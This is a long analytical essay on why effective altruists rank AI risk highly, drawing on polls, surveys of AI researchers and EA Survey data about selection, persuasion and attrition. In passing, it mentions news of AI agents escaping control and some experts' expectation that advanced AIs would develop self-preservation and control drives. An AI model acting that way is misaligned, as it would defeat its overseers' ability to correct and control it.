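Another problem, collider bias, can create a false correlation or hide a real one. It arises when the traits being compared affect who enters the sample. Suppose that 10% of a population of 1,000 have technical training and 10% are worried about AI, and that the two traits are unrelated. Half of the people with one or both traits join the movement, as do 2% of the people with neither.

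| | In the population | Join the movement |
|---|---|---|
| Technical and concerned | 10 | 5 |
| Technical, not concerned | 90 | 45 |
| Concerned, not technical | 90 | 45 |
| Neither | 810 | about 16 |

Of the 50 technical members, 5 (10%) are concerned, compared with 45 of the 61 others (74%). A survey of members would make technical training appear to reduce concern about AI, even though it has no effect. The correlation appears because technical people can join without being concerned, while most other members joined because they were concerned.

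The same joining rule could hide a large real effect. If 74% of technical people in the population were concerned, compared with 10% of everyone else, half of the technical people would still join, and 74% of those who joined would be concerned. Because 74% of the other members would also be concerned, a survey of members would find no difference between the two groups.

Whether this bias occurs depends on how the traits combine to affect joining. Suppose instead that 1% of people with neither trait join, 7% of people with one trait and 49% of people with both, so that each trait multiplies the chance of joining by seven. If the traits are unrelated in the population, about 44% of members will be concerned, whether or not they are technical. Selection then creates no false correlation, but it still raises the share of concerned people from 10% in the population to 44% among members.

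Members seem to join for different reasons, which makes collider bias likely. In 2019, people who had got involved through The Life You Can Save, an organisation that promotes giving to fight global poverty, had 2.3 times the odds of giving poverty a higher rating, compared with similar people who had come by other routes. LessWrong readers may instead have joined because of AI. If men and women, or programmers and teachers, tend to join by different routes, differences between them within the movement will partly reflect those routes.

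Similar selection can happen again after people join. In 2020, highly engaged women and non-binary people supported longtermist causes about as much as highly engaged men did. Perhaps gender stops mattering once people know the arguments well. Or members who don't share those priorities may rarely become highly engaged, so that highly engaged women are mostly those who already agreed with the men. In that case, the gender gap would disappear among the most engaged members even if women in general still differed from men.

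The joining rates in these examples are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. A random sample of the general public would avoid the problem, because being technical or worried about AI would not affect who was in it.

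## Whether the same traits go with concern outside the community

If being young, male or technically trained makes people fear an AI catastrophe, it should also do so among people who have never heard of effective altruism. Polls of the general public can test this.

However, polls measure at least three different attitudes: general unease about AI, belief that it could cause extinction, and ranking that danger above most other problems. People can dislike what AI is doing to jobs and schools without expecting it to kill anyone, or think extinction is a real possibility and still care more about the cost of living. Effective altruists are unusual for holding the third attitude, so the most common polls, which measure general unease, are the least relevant to them.

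### General unease

Unease about AI is widespread in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of adults feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% feel more excited than concerned. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) covers an October poll in which 64% thought development was too fast. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compares five surveys that worded the question differently and finds more negative than positive views in all five.

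Women are more negative about AI than men. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that 18% of British women agree that AI is positive for humanity and 44% disagree, while men are more evenly divided. YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 Americans in the spring and found that 50% of women and 40% of men expected AI to have a negative effect on society, as did 48% of people without a college degree and 40% of people with one. On these figures, a movement of highly educated men should be less uneasy about AI than the public is.

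The relationship between age and concern about AI has changed. In 2021 only 31% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited, below the national figure. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) reports that the share had risen to 55% by 2026. Gallup (2026) also found that opinion of AI had worsened most among young adults. But Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that over-65s were more likely than under-30s to say AI was moving too fast. Young effective altruists were already giving AI risk high ratings in 2020, when other people their age were relatively relaxed about AI.

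### Fear of extinction

The spring poll also asked how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table compares the answers with expectations about AI's effect on society.

| Group | Expect a negative effect on society | Very concerned about extinction | Very or somewhat concerned | Not very or not at all concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 46% | 18% | 45% | 38% |
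| Men | 40% | 16% | 45% | 40% |
| Women | 50% | 20% | 46% | 35% |
| Aged 18–29 | 44% | 15% | 43% | 35% |
| Aged 65 and over | 44% | 17% | 44% | 41% |
| White | 48% | 14% | 43% | 41% |
| Black | 30% | 25% | 45% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 39% | 27% | 47% | 28% |
| No college degree | 48% | 20% | 46% | 32% |
| College degree | 40% | 14% | 43% | 48% |

Men and women were almost equally likely to be concerned, and so were the youngest and oldest adults. If effective altruists were as likely to be concerned as other Americans of the same gender, about 45% of them would be, the same as in the country as a whole. The clearest difference was by education, and it counts against the demographic explanation. Nearly half of graduates were not concerned, compared with a third of non-graduates. Non-graduates were also more likely to answer "not sure".

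These comparisons are imprecise because the margin of error is 3.8 points for the whole sample, which implies five or six points for each gender and more for each age group. The survey could therefore have missed a real gap of several points between men and women, but probably not a large one.

YouGov also draws its samples from an opt-in panel, which anyone can join, and weights them to match the population. Roser excluded such panels because they can be badly wrong, especially about young people. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. Careless or joking answers could hide a real age difference in the YouGov figures. An earlier YouGov poll did find one, with under-30s twice as likely as over-65s to worry about extinction from AI.

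Wording greatly changes the overall level of concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans said in September that they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival". It is easier to agree that something could potentially threaten survival than that it will end the human race. The poll also came after news about AI agents escaping control. Even so, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents doing so. Much of the public's fear is therefore about misuse, whereas the classic case for AI risk is mostly about machines that people cannot control.

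Politics has become a better predictor of concern about AI than age or gender. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried in 2023, but the latest figures are 61% and 44%. About 70% of effective altruists are on the left or centre left. If liberals make up 30% of the public, replacing conservatives with liberals until liberals reach 70% would now raise the share who are worried by about seven percentage points (0.4 × 17). In 2023 the same change would have lowered it by about one point. Effective altruists already rated AI risk about as highly as global poverty in 2022, so this political divide came too late to explain their concern.

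### What the "white male effect" predicts

Research on other hazards suggests that white men would worry less about AI risk than other people. In 1994 the risk researchers James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported that white American men gave lower risk ratings than white women and non-white men and women to a long list of dangers, such as nuclear waste and chemical pollution. Later researchers called this the white male effect. Most of it came from roughly 30% of the white men, who gave very low ratings. These men tended to be better educated, richer and more conservative than the others, and they trusted experts and authorities more.

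Researchers have suggested that white men see less danger in technologies because they more often create, manage and profit from them. They have also suggested that people play down a hazard when taking it seriously would threaten a way of life that gives them status.

Applied to AI, the finding implies that a mostly white and male movement should be less worried than the public. In line with that prediction, men are less likely than women to be "very concerned" about extinction, and white respondents (14%) are much less likely to be so than Black (25%) or Hispanic ones (27%). But the racial gap almost disappears when the "somewhat concerned" are included, and white Americans are the most likely to expect AI to harm society. YouGov's published results also give gender and race separately, so they do not show how white men compare with everyone else.

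In the spring poll, 49% of people with family incomes below $50,000 were concerned about extinction, compared with 43% of those with incomes above $100,000. These figures don't support the reply a critic could make, that AI is a special case because it threatens the rich too.

The white male effect may not apply well to effective altruists, because it came mostly from men who were conservative and trusted the authorities. Most effective altruists lean left, and many distrust the companies and governments in charge of AI. Still, being white and male is an unpromising explanation for unusually high concern about AI, since these traits usually go with less fear of technological hazards.

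### From fear to priority

The public differs from effective altruists much more in how it ranks the danger from AI than in whether it fears it. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, of whom 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, including people who were thinking of its effects on jobs or schools.

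The two answers were hardly related. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. About 7% of the voters who expected extinction therefore named AI (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of the rest (4 out of 73). In the 2024 EA Survey, 35% of respondents called AI risk the top priority. Voters were choosing among national issues, while effective altruists were rating causes for donations and careers, but differences in wording are unlikely to account for most of a gap this large.

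Some voters who called extinction likely may not have meant it seriously enough to affect their decisions. Others may believe it but see nothing they or a politician could do. In either case, a theory of why effective altruists are unusual has to explain why they act on a fear that many other people report but set aside. Age, gender and education could still affect who acts on it. Only about 60 people in the poll both expected extinction and named AI as a top issue, too few to show how they differ from other voters.

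### People who work in technology

Polls of the public come closer than the EA Survey does to testing Matthews's claim about computer science majors. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* asked 2,177 Americans early in 2026 whether they worried that a technology of any kind would end the human race. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned and 51% were not, compared with 41% and 45% of all adults.

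That doesn't suggest technical people are especially afraid, but the comparison is rough. In the spring poll, 15% of adults had worked in the industry. If the share was similar in this poll, the group would be about 330 people, with a margin of error of nearly eight points. The category also includes salespeople and recruiters at software companies but leaves out programmers at banks or hospitals.

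Fear of AI is more strongly linked to how much people say they know about it. In a late 2024 YouGov poll described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, 36% of adults worried that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. But people are poor judges of their own expertise, and someone who has watched many videos about the dangers of AI may claim to know more than a cautious engineer would. Surveys of AI researchers avoid this problem by selecting people based on their publications.

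### What AI researchers believe, and which of them answer

The largest of these surveys, published by AI Impacts in January 2024, had 2,778 respondents who had presented or published work at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections from researchers, some of whom distrusted the survey because funders linked to effective altruism had supported AI Impacts.

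Some researchers objected to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read them and declined to take part. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risks carefully before giving a number.

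The other objection was about who had answered. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, and only about 14% responded. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation, suspected that the respondents were disproportionately junior people with less email, or people keen to share their views. She also noted that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that the team had invited more people from more conferences than in earlier rounds, that her colleagues held a wide range of views, and that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting extinction.

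A low response rate allows a large bias but does not prove that there is one. If researchers who would put the risk at 5% or more were twice as likely to respond as the others, their true share would be 33%, compared with 50% among respondents. If their true share were only 10%, they would number about 2,000 of the 20,000, and roughly 1,390 of them would have had to respond. Their response rate would then be nearly 70%, compared with less than 8% for everyone else. A difference that large is hard to believe in an emailed survey on many topics. Selection could therefore have exaggerated the concern considerably, but it probably does not explain most of it.

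The figures are also almost three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. They show that substantial concern among researchers is not new, but they are a poor guide to its current level.

### What concerned experts know

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a smaller survey on how worried researchers differ from unworried ones. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a major machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two thirds of the 111 participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge that also funded the study. Participants rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, then their agreement with nine statements about AI.

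Their answers fell into two clusters. Some participants saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others thought that advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Many held mixed views: 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

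Of the participants, 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though Field's summary gives this as the share who had heard of it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Familiarity went with concern. Among participants who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

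But the relationship is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, which means familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The correlation between familiarity and the view that researchers should be concerned was just 0.09. The handful of safety researchers may also have produced part of the pattern, since they presumably entered the field because they were worried and learned its vocabulary there. They averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

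Field also tried to change participants' minds. Each participant read either one of three short warnings about technology or a short news article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what long study would do, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey.

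Technical knowledge went with less concern, if anything. Participants who knew more about Markov random fields, an advanced topic in machine learning, were more likely to say that human-level AI was too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). Field acknowledges that experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond, so these percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole profession.

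The public seems at least as worried as the researchers, although the two groups were not asked identical questions in these surveys. In AI Impacts' informal polls, Americans who had not yet read any arguments gave an average estimate of 24%, while half of the researchers gave 5% or less for much the same outcome. A few very high answers can pull up an average, so the real difference is probably smaller. Since the researchers, who are the most technical group, appear no more worried than the public, it is hard to argue that people fear AI because they are technical.

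### Traits that matter only together

The simple demographic explanation, that each trait typical of effective altruists makes people more afraid of AI, fits poorly with evidence from outside the movement. Men and young adults are no more worried about extinction than other Americans, graduates are if anything less worried, and there is no sign that technical work makes people much more worried. The traits could still raise concern in combination, even if none of them does so alone.

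Technical training might affect only people who have studied the case for AI risk. Imagine that 10% of technical people and 2% of everyone else have done so, and that concern is distributed like this:

| | Have studied the case | Have not | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical people | 80% concerned | 41% concerned | 45% concerned |
| Everyone else | 50% concerned | 45% concerned | 45% concerned |

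A poll of the public would find no difference in concern between technical people and others. But among people who had studied the case, technical people would be far more likely to be worried, and the movement recruits mostly from them. The figures would not show whether technical people understand the arguments better or just find this kind of argument more appealing.

Ordinary polls are too small to detect such combinations. Of the 1,099 people in YouGov's sample, 283 were under 30, about half were men, 15% had worked in technology and 35% had a degree. If these traits were unrelated, the sample would contain about seven young male graduates who had worked in technology. Finding 400 of them would take a poll of about 60,000 people, and few of those 400 would have spent much time on the arguments effective altruists discuss.

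## Whether members were concerned before they joined

If effective altruists prioritise AI mainly because people who already feared it were more likely to join, most of them should have arrived with that priority, rather than switching to it after the community persuaded them. The 2019 EA Survey asked respondents whether the cause they most prioritised when they first got involved was different from their current one and, if so, what it had been.

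Rethink Charity found that 42% of the 1,944 people who answered had changed cause. Among those who had changed and whose answers the analysts coded, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change. The question did not ask for people's current cause, so the analysts looked at what the same people chose when they had to pick a single broad area. Of those who picked the long-term future, 55% had changed cause since joining, compared with 16% of those who picked global poverty.

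The long-term future is a broader category than AI. It was chosen by 85% of the people who had named AI risk as their top priority, but also by most of those who had named nuclear security or biosecurity. Among people who had started with poverty or animal welfare and later changed their top priority, AI risk was the most common new choice, though fewer than half had chosen it.

### What the 2019 answers rule out

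These answers rule out the simplest selection explanation, that the community only attracts people who already hold the belief. If that were true, hardly anyone who picked the long-term future would have switched to it from another cause.

Some of the 55% may only have moved from one longtermist cause to another, such as from nuclear weapons to AI. Even so, by a rough calculation, at least nine percentage points of the support for the long-term future in 2019 came from people who had switched to it from other causes, if their memories were accurate. About 41% of respondents picked the long-term future, and 45% of these had kept the same cause since joining, which makes about 18% of all respondents. About another 13% had changed cause after starting with something other than poverty or climate change. Even if all of them had started with a longtermist cause, only about 32% of all respondents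 would have started with one.

The answers do not rule out selection for people who are easy to persuade. For example, 100 donors who enjoy following an argument to a surprising conclusion might join to fight poverty, with no concern about AI, and 60 of them might switch to AI after discussions with other members. If the same discussions would have convinced only 10 out of 100 ordinary donors, most of the switches depended on who had joined.

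Members may also misremember their earlier views. They may recall them as closer to their current views than they were, which would hide some changes. Or they may fit their own past to a familiar story, since many members already believed that newcomers start with poverty and move on to AI. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* gives an example of inaccurate recall from a later survey. People whom the analysts could match across surveys had rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.4 out of 10 soon after FTX collapsed in 2022, but a year later they recalled it as 6.9. Rethink Priorities suggests that they may have been remembering a slightly later and gloomier moment. Similar confusion about timing could affect memories of "when I first got involved".

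People who had left by 2019 are also missing from the data. Suppose 100 people join out of concern about poverty, 20 switch to AI and stay, and half of the other 80 leave. A survey of the remaining 60 members would then show that a third had switched, when only a fifth of those who joined did.

Two details suggest that this distortion was not enormous. Changers had been in the movement for 3.6 years on average, compared with 3.2 for everyone else, and in almost every joining year, fewer than half had changed. If people who were never persuaded kept leaving, or if persuasion took many years, changers should make up a steadily larger share of the older cohorts. The small difference in time since joining fits better with people changing their minds soon after they joined, although the cohorts may also have arrived with different priorities.

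### Following the same people

Comparing the same person's answers from different years avoids relying on their memory. The EA Survey's analysts can do this for people who give the same email address each time. The team encrypts the addresses to keep respondents anonymous.

Hurford and Barnett used this method to study views on AI in *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time* (2017). They matched 184 people who took both the 2015 and 2017 surveys and counted how many had moved each cause into or out of the top two ratings.

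| Change between 2015 and 2017 | AI risk | Global poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it to a top or near-top priority | 36 people (19.6%) | 9 people (4.9%) |
| Lowered it from a top or near-top priority | 7 people (3.8%) | 17 people (9.2%) |
| Raised it to the top priority | 24 people (13.0%) | 11 people (6.0%) |
| Lowered it from the top priority | 13 people (7.1%) | 35 people (19.0%) |

The number of people in this group who rated AI risk a top or near-top priority therefore rose by 29 in two years, which raised their share of the group by about 16 percentage points. Nobody joined or left the group, so changes in membership cannot explain the rise. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because if people were equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 36 to 7 would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. The evidence about the top rating alone is weaker, since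 chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 24 to 13 about one time in ten.

This is the best direct evidence that members changed their minds about AI after joining, but the 184 people were not typical. *EA Survey 2018 Series* reports that only 16% of the effective altruists who gave an address in 2015 gave the same one in 2017, which implies that the analysts could not match roughly 970 people. If the share of those people who lowered the priority they gave AI was just 3 percentage points larger than the share who raised it, that would cancel out the 29 gains among the 184. The study therefore shows that many committed members came to favour AI, but not that the average person who joined by 2015 did.

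It also can't show what persuaded them. A member might have read a book that any outsider could have read, or reacted to news about AI. To isolate the community's influence, researchers would need to compare members with similar people who followed the same news but never joined.

Hurford and Barnett also compared veterans, who had heard of effective altruism by 2013, with people who had heard of it later. In 2017 veterans were about evenly divided on whether AI was a top or near-top priority, while newcomers were less favourable. Hurford and Barnett thought this supported the idea that exposure to the movement increases concern about AI. But many early members came from LessWrong, so veterans may have been more concerned from the start. Such comparisons can also mislead because newcomers in different years didn't start with the same views. Newcomers were less keen than veterans on poverty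 as a cause in the 2015 survey, but keener in the 2017 one.

The survey team does not appear to have published a similar analysis of AI views for later years. It has the data for one, since it has tracked the political views of the same people between 2022 and 2024. If those people's ratings of AI risk rose as much as everyone else's over that period, changes in membership would be unlikely to explain the recent rise.

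### Whether the causes brought them in

People may also join because a movement already works on the problem they care about. *EA Survey* describes a survey from the winter of 2023–24 in which respondents said whether they would still have got involved if the community had not been significantly engaged with the causes that most interested them at the time. Of the respondents, 57.2% thought it at least probable that they would have, while 31.5% thought it more likely that they would not.

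Most respondents also said that the movement's general ideas had mattered more to them than its specific causes. For perhaps a third of members, though, the choice of causes seems to have been decisive. This is substantial selection on entry, but it need not favour AI. The 31.5% would include someone who joined only to buy malaria nets as well as someone who joined only to work on AI.

The effect on the movement's priorities depends on which joiners were most attached to their cause. Suppose 20 of every 100 joiners are mainly interested in AI, and half of those 20 would have stayed away from a movement that ignored it. Without them, those mainly interested in AI would be 10 of the remaining 90, or 11% instead of 20%. But if a similar proportion of the people interested in poverty would have stayed away from a movement that ignored poverty, working on both causes brings in both groups and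 need not tilt the membership towards either.

The answers are also guesses about a hypothetical situation, and they come only from people who joined. They leave out everyone whom the movement's causes deterred from joining, such as someone who read about effective altruism and disliked its interest in AI. These people matter as much to selection on entry as those the causes attract.

### Changes in the mix and changes of mind

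Highly engaged members are more concerned about AI, so the average rating will rise if they make up more of the sample. In a discussion of *EA Survey*, a reader asked whether shifts like this might explain the trend in priorities. David Moss said that the share of highly engaged respondents had risen from 44% in 2019 to 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022. He agreed that such shifts would contribute, but pointed out that ratings of AI risk had risen among both more and less engaged respondents.

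As with gender, the contribution equals the change in the group's share multiplied by the gap between the groups. In 2022, highly engaged respondents were 21 percentage points more likely than the rest to give their highest rating only to longtermist causes. If the gap had been the same in 2019, the increase in engagement would have raised the overall figure by 0.11 × 21, or about 2.3 percentage points.

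For AI risk alone, an invented example shows how the two kinds of change combine. The groups' average ratings are 0.6 points apart, and both rise by 0.2:

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged: average rating | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Everyone else: average rating | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Share who are highly engaged | 44% | 55% |
| Overall average | 3.56 | 3.83 |

The overall average rises by about 0.27. The change in the mix of groups accounts for 0.11 × 0.6, or about 0.07, and the rise within the groups accounts for the other 0.2. On these numbers, greater engagement explains about a quarter of the increase.

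A rise within both groups still doesn't prove that individuals changed their minds, because the people in each group also change. If the less engaged members who care least about AI stop answering the survey, the average for that group will rise even if nobody's opinion changes. Existing members becoming more involved could have the opposite effect. In the example, someone who rates AI risk at 3.6 and moves from the less engaged group to the highly engaged one lowers both averages, because 3.6 is above the average of the first group and below the average of the second. In that case, the observed rise in both groups would understate how much opinions had shifted.

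Newcomers' priorities changed too. In 2015, members in their first year strongly favoured neartermist causes. First-year members in 2018 to 2020 were much more favourable to longtermist ones, although the survey questions had changed somewhat. By 2022, after analysts adjusted for engagement and other traits, more recent joiners rated most causes higher, including longtermist ones, so veterans' earlier lead in support for longtermist causes had disappeared. Either the movement had begun attracting people who already shared its newer priorities, or newcomers were adopting them within months.

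*EA Survey 2024* found that only AI risk and animal welfare had gained support since 2022. Support for biosecurity fell, and agreement that the very long-term future matters most fell slightly. If the movement had simply gained longtermists or lost everyone else, support for all longtermist causes should have risen, so something specific to AI was raising its rating. By 2024, AI was advancing fast enough to give members an obvious reason to reconsider, but an influx of people interested only in AI could have produced the same pattern.

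### Persuasion among the most engaged

Persuasion and attrition could each explain the link between engagement and concern about AI. Involved members may hear more arguments about AI, or members who dislike the focus on AI may leave before they become very involved.

The 2019 answers suggest that persuasion explains at least part of the concern about AI risk. The odds of having changed cause were about 1.9 times as high for highly engaged members as for less engaged members. If the most involved members were just the people who had always cared about AI, they should have changed cause less often than others. Respondents in 2022 and 2024 also tended to agree that they had learned a lot from members with different priorities, and in 2022 highly engaged respondents agreed more strongly.

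Members who learn from other members may be persuaded by their arguments, or may adopt a view because others hold it. One reader of the 2022 results said it was no surprise that longtermism had many supporters, because most of the money for building the movement went to longtermist projects. Moss doubted that funding had a simple proportional effect on support, but guessed that much of the influence moving people towards longtermist causes came from the support of the movement's elites. If so, many members really did change their minds, but not by independently judging the case for AI risk.

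### Who leaves

Many people leave effective altruism. *EA Survey 2018 Series* compares three estimates of how many remain after four or five years. Matching email addresses across surveys gives about 16%, which is far too low because people change addresses or skip a survey. Giving What We Can's records suggest about 74% after five years, based on an annual loss of 5.8% of its members. Comparing the number of people who took an early survey with the number of 2018 respondents who said they had joined by then gives about 60%. Peter Hurford, who wrote the analysis, considered this last estimate the most believable.

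Hurford guessed that most people leave for ordinary reasons, such as graduating, moving to another city, having children or losing interest. Interviewees for *Retention in EA* gave a more mixed account of why people leave. Eleven mentioned failing to find a way to contribute, and nine mentioned a poor cultural fit, disagreement about causes or conflict with other members. Seven mentioned big life events, and five mentioned burnout or mental health. Disagreement about AI could explain some of the nine answers, but the category is too broad to show how many.

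Attrition can raise members' average concern about AI even if nobody leaves because of AI. *More empirical data on value drift*, a review of several estimates of the drop-out rate, concluded that highly engaged members were less likely to leave than earlier figures had suggested. These members are also more concerned about AI, so the average would rise if most of those who left were less engaged.

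People who disagree with the movement's priorities also seem less attached to it. In *EA Survey 2022*, respondents who favoured longtermist over neartermist causes were more satisfied with the community (a correlation of 0.25) and more likely to expect to be involved in three years (0.29). Both relationships remained after the analysts accounted for engagement, gender and several other traits.

A correlation of 0.29 could greatly affect the group's makeup if people acted on their expectations. Suppose 40% of a group favour longtermist causes and 60% of all members stay for four or five years. If staying were as closely tied to cause preferences as these expectations were, about 77% of the longtermists and 48% of the others would remain, and the longtermist share would rise from 40% to 52%. The difference should be smaller if most people leave for ordinary reasons. If 66% of longtermists and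 56% of the others stayed, the share would rise only to 44%.

Both figures are smaller than the 16-point rise that Hurford and Barnett found among the same people in just two years, although that study measured only concern about AI, in a self-selected group. The link with staying may also have weakened. In 2024, people who rated AI risk highly were still more satisfied than others, but they were hardly more likely to expect to stay than people who gave it a middling rating.

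### Complaints about the focus on AI

The late 2023 survey asked 398 people what made them dissatisfied with the community, and 304 gave reasons. Rethink Priorities sorted the reasons by topic and by how important respondents said each one was. Among the people who gave reasons, 22% cited the choice of causes as very important, 20% the movement's leadership, 19% diversity and inclusion, and 18% scandals. A separate category for complaints about too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism accounted for 16%, or about 49 people.

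That category overlaps heavily with the choice of causes. About 68% of the people who complained about causes mentioned too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism, and many of the others said that animals or global health got too little attention. So the focus on AI was a common complaint, but not the main one.

Women and non-binary people were more likely than men to complain about the choice of causes and the focus on AI. Men more often mentioned scandals, leadership and the quality of the community's reasoning. In the 2022 survey, respondents who were not men were also less satisfied (6.93 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for men) and somewhat less likely to expect to stay. If the women who object to the focus on AI tend to leave, surveys of the remaining members will understate the gender gap.

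In the same late-2023 survey, 39% of respondents said they had become less engaged over the past year, compared with 29% who had become more engaged. The survey included only people who still cared enough to fill it in. A reader noticed that middling-to-low satisfaction scores had become more common since 2022 while the lowest score had almost disappeared, and suspected that the unhappiest members had already left. Moss replied that too few people had ever chosen the lowest scores to support that conclusion.

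### New routes into the movement

Recruitment is changing, which could alter these patterns. William MacAskill observed in a 2025 memo, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, that AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses. Students worried about AI can now join those groups instead of a movement that also promotes malaria nets and animal welfare.

Separate AI safety groups could make new effective altruists either more or less likely to be concerned about AI before they join. Where both kinds of group exist, students interested in AI may skip effective altruism, leaving it with more newcomers who care about other causes. Where the effective altruism group has closed, the AI safety group may be the main route into the movement, and its members will already be concerned when they arrive. Students who would once have joined because of poverty and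 become concerned about AI later may then never join.

Departures could also start to lower average concern about AI. MacAskill described people heavily involved in AI safety who regarded effective altruism as a "legacy movement" that would fade away. If they stop identifying with it, the movement will lose some of its most concerned members, and surveys will show less concern even if nobody has become less worried. Any such departures by 2024 were too few to stop the average rating from rising.

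MacAskill was reporting an impression and gave no figures for how many groups had closed or what their members did next. Moss has said that Rethink Priorities is working on a study that compares introducing people to effective altruism with introducing them to AI, including whether the two approaches recruit different people. Because the study would examine people as they are recruited, it could measure part of the selection that researchers can only infer from surveys of existing members.

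## Values and habits of reasoning as the traits selected

Demographic traits explain little of the disagreement among members, and many members changed their priorities after joining. Both findings would make sense if the community mainly selected people for how they think about doing good. A retired teacher who wants to help as many strangers as possible with each dollar would then have more reason to join than a young programmer who believes that charity begins at home.

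### The ideas that go with concern about AI

In 2022 the EA Survey's analysts began asking respondents about several ideas that might influence their priorities. One was being "roughly risk-neutral", which means judging a gamble by its average result. A risk-neutral donor values a 1% chance of saving 10,000 people as much as saving 100 for certain. Another idea concerned digital minds, which are computer systems that have experiences of their own.

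| Idea | Agreed in 2022 | Disagreed in 2022 | Average answer in 2024 | People who agree rate AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable supporting low-probability, high-impact work | 66% | 19% | mild agreement | higher |
| Effects on the very long-term future matter most | 46% | 37% | neutral | higher |
| Roughly risk-neutral, even if this makes having no impact more likely | 37% | 41% | neutral | higher |
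| Most of the future's expected value lies in digital minds | 27% | 43% | mild disagreement | higher |
| The community should defer to mainstream experts on most topics | 23% | 46% | mild disagreement | lower |

Average agreement changed by at most about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale between the two surveys. Opinion on the long-term future was split, with more people somewhat agreeing or somewhat disagreeing than choosing the middle option.

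In the discussion of *EA Survey*, David Moss reported a correlation of 0.457 between agreeing that the long-term future matters most and favouring longtermist over neartermist causes. One answer therefore accounts for about 21% of the variation in the other (0.457 squared). No model of priorities in 2018 explained more than 17%, even with gender, age, diet and group membership combined. But this comparison overstates how much the attitude explains, because believing that the long-term future matters most is already close to favouring longtermist causes.

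If concern for future generations were the main influence, these ideas should also predict support for work on pandemics and nuclear war, which could end humanity's future too. They predicted that support much more weakly. Moss thought the divide between the two clusters of causes was "more epistemic", meaning it had more to do with what people count as good evidence than with how much they value the distant future. Comfort with low-probability work predicted people's preferences about as well as the statement about the long-term future did. That is consistent with how the causes differ, since pandemics have killed millions of people, while the case for an AI catastrophe depends more on argument.

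Many members rate AI risk highly without holding these views. About 70% of respondents in 2024 called it a top or near-top priority. If agreement was still close to its 2022 level, at least 24% (70 minus 46) did so without agreeing that the long-term future matters most, and at least 33% did so without endorsing risk neutrality. One reader of the 2024 results asked why anyone would need longtermism to worry about something that could happen within ten years. The analysts replied that longtermism and concern about AI still tend to go together, noting that people who rated AI risk highly gave longtermist causes almost twice as large a share of the movement's resources as people who rated it low.

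### How attitudes could carry the effect of gender

In 2022, men, younger respondents and highly engaged respondents were more likely to endorse the four ideas that are associated with concern about AI. Highly engaged respondents were also less keen on deferring to experts. Ethnicity, student status and living in the United States made little difference.

Gender could therefore influence concern about AI through mediation, in which one trait affects an outcome by way of another. The size of this indirect effect is:

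effect through the attitude = difference in attitude between the groups × effect of the attitude on ratings

Suppose men agree with supporting low-probability work half a point more than women do on average, and each extra point of agreement raises a person's rating of AI risk by 0.4 points. This attitude would then make men's average rating of AI risk 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points higher. If the total gap between men and women is 0.25 points, only 0.05 points would remain between men and women with the same attitude. Controlling for attitudes would therefore hide most of the effect of gender, just as controlling for LessWrong membership can.

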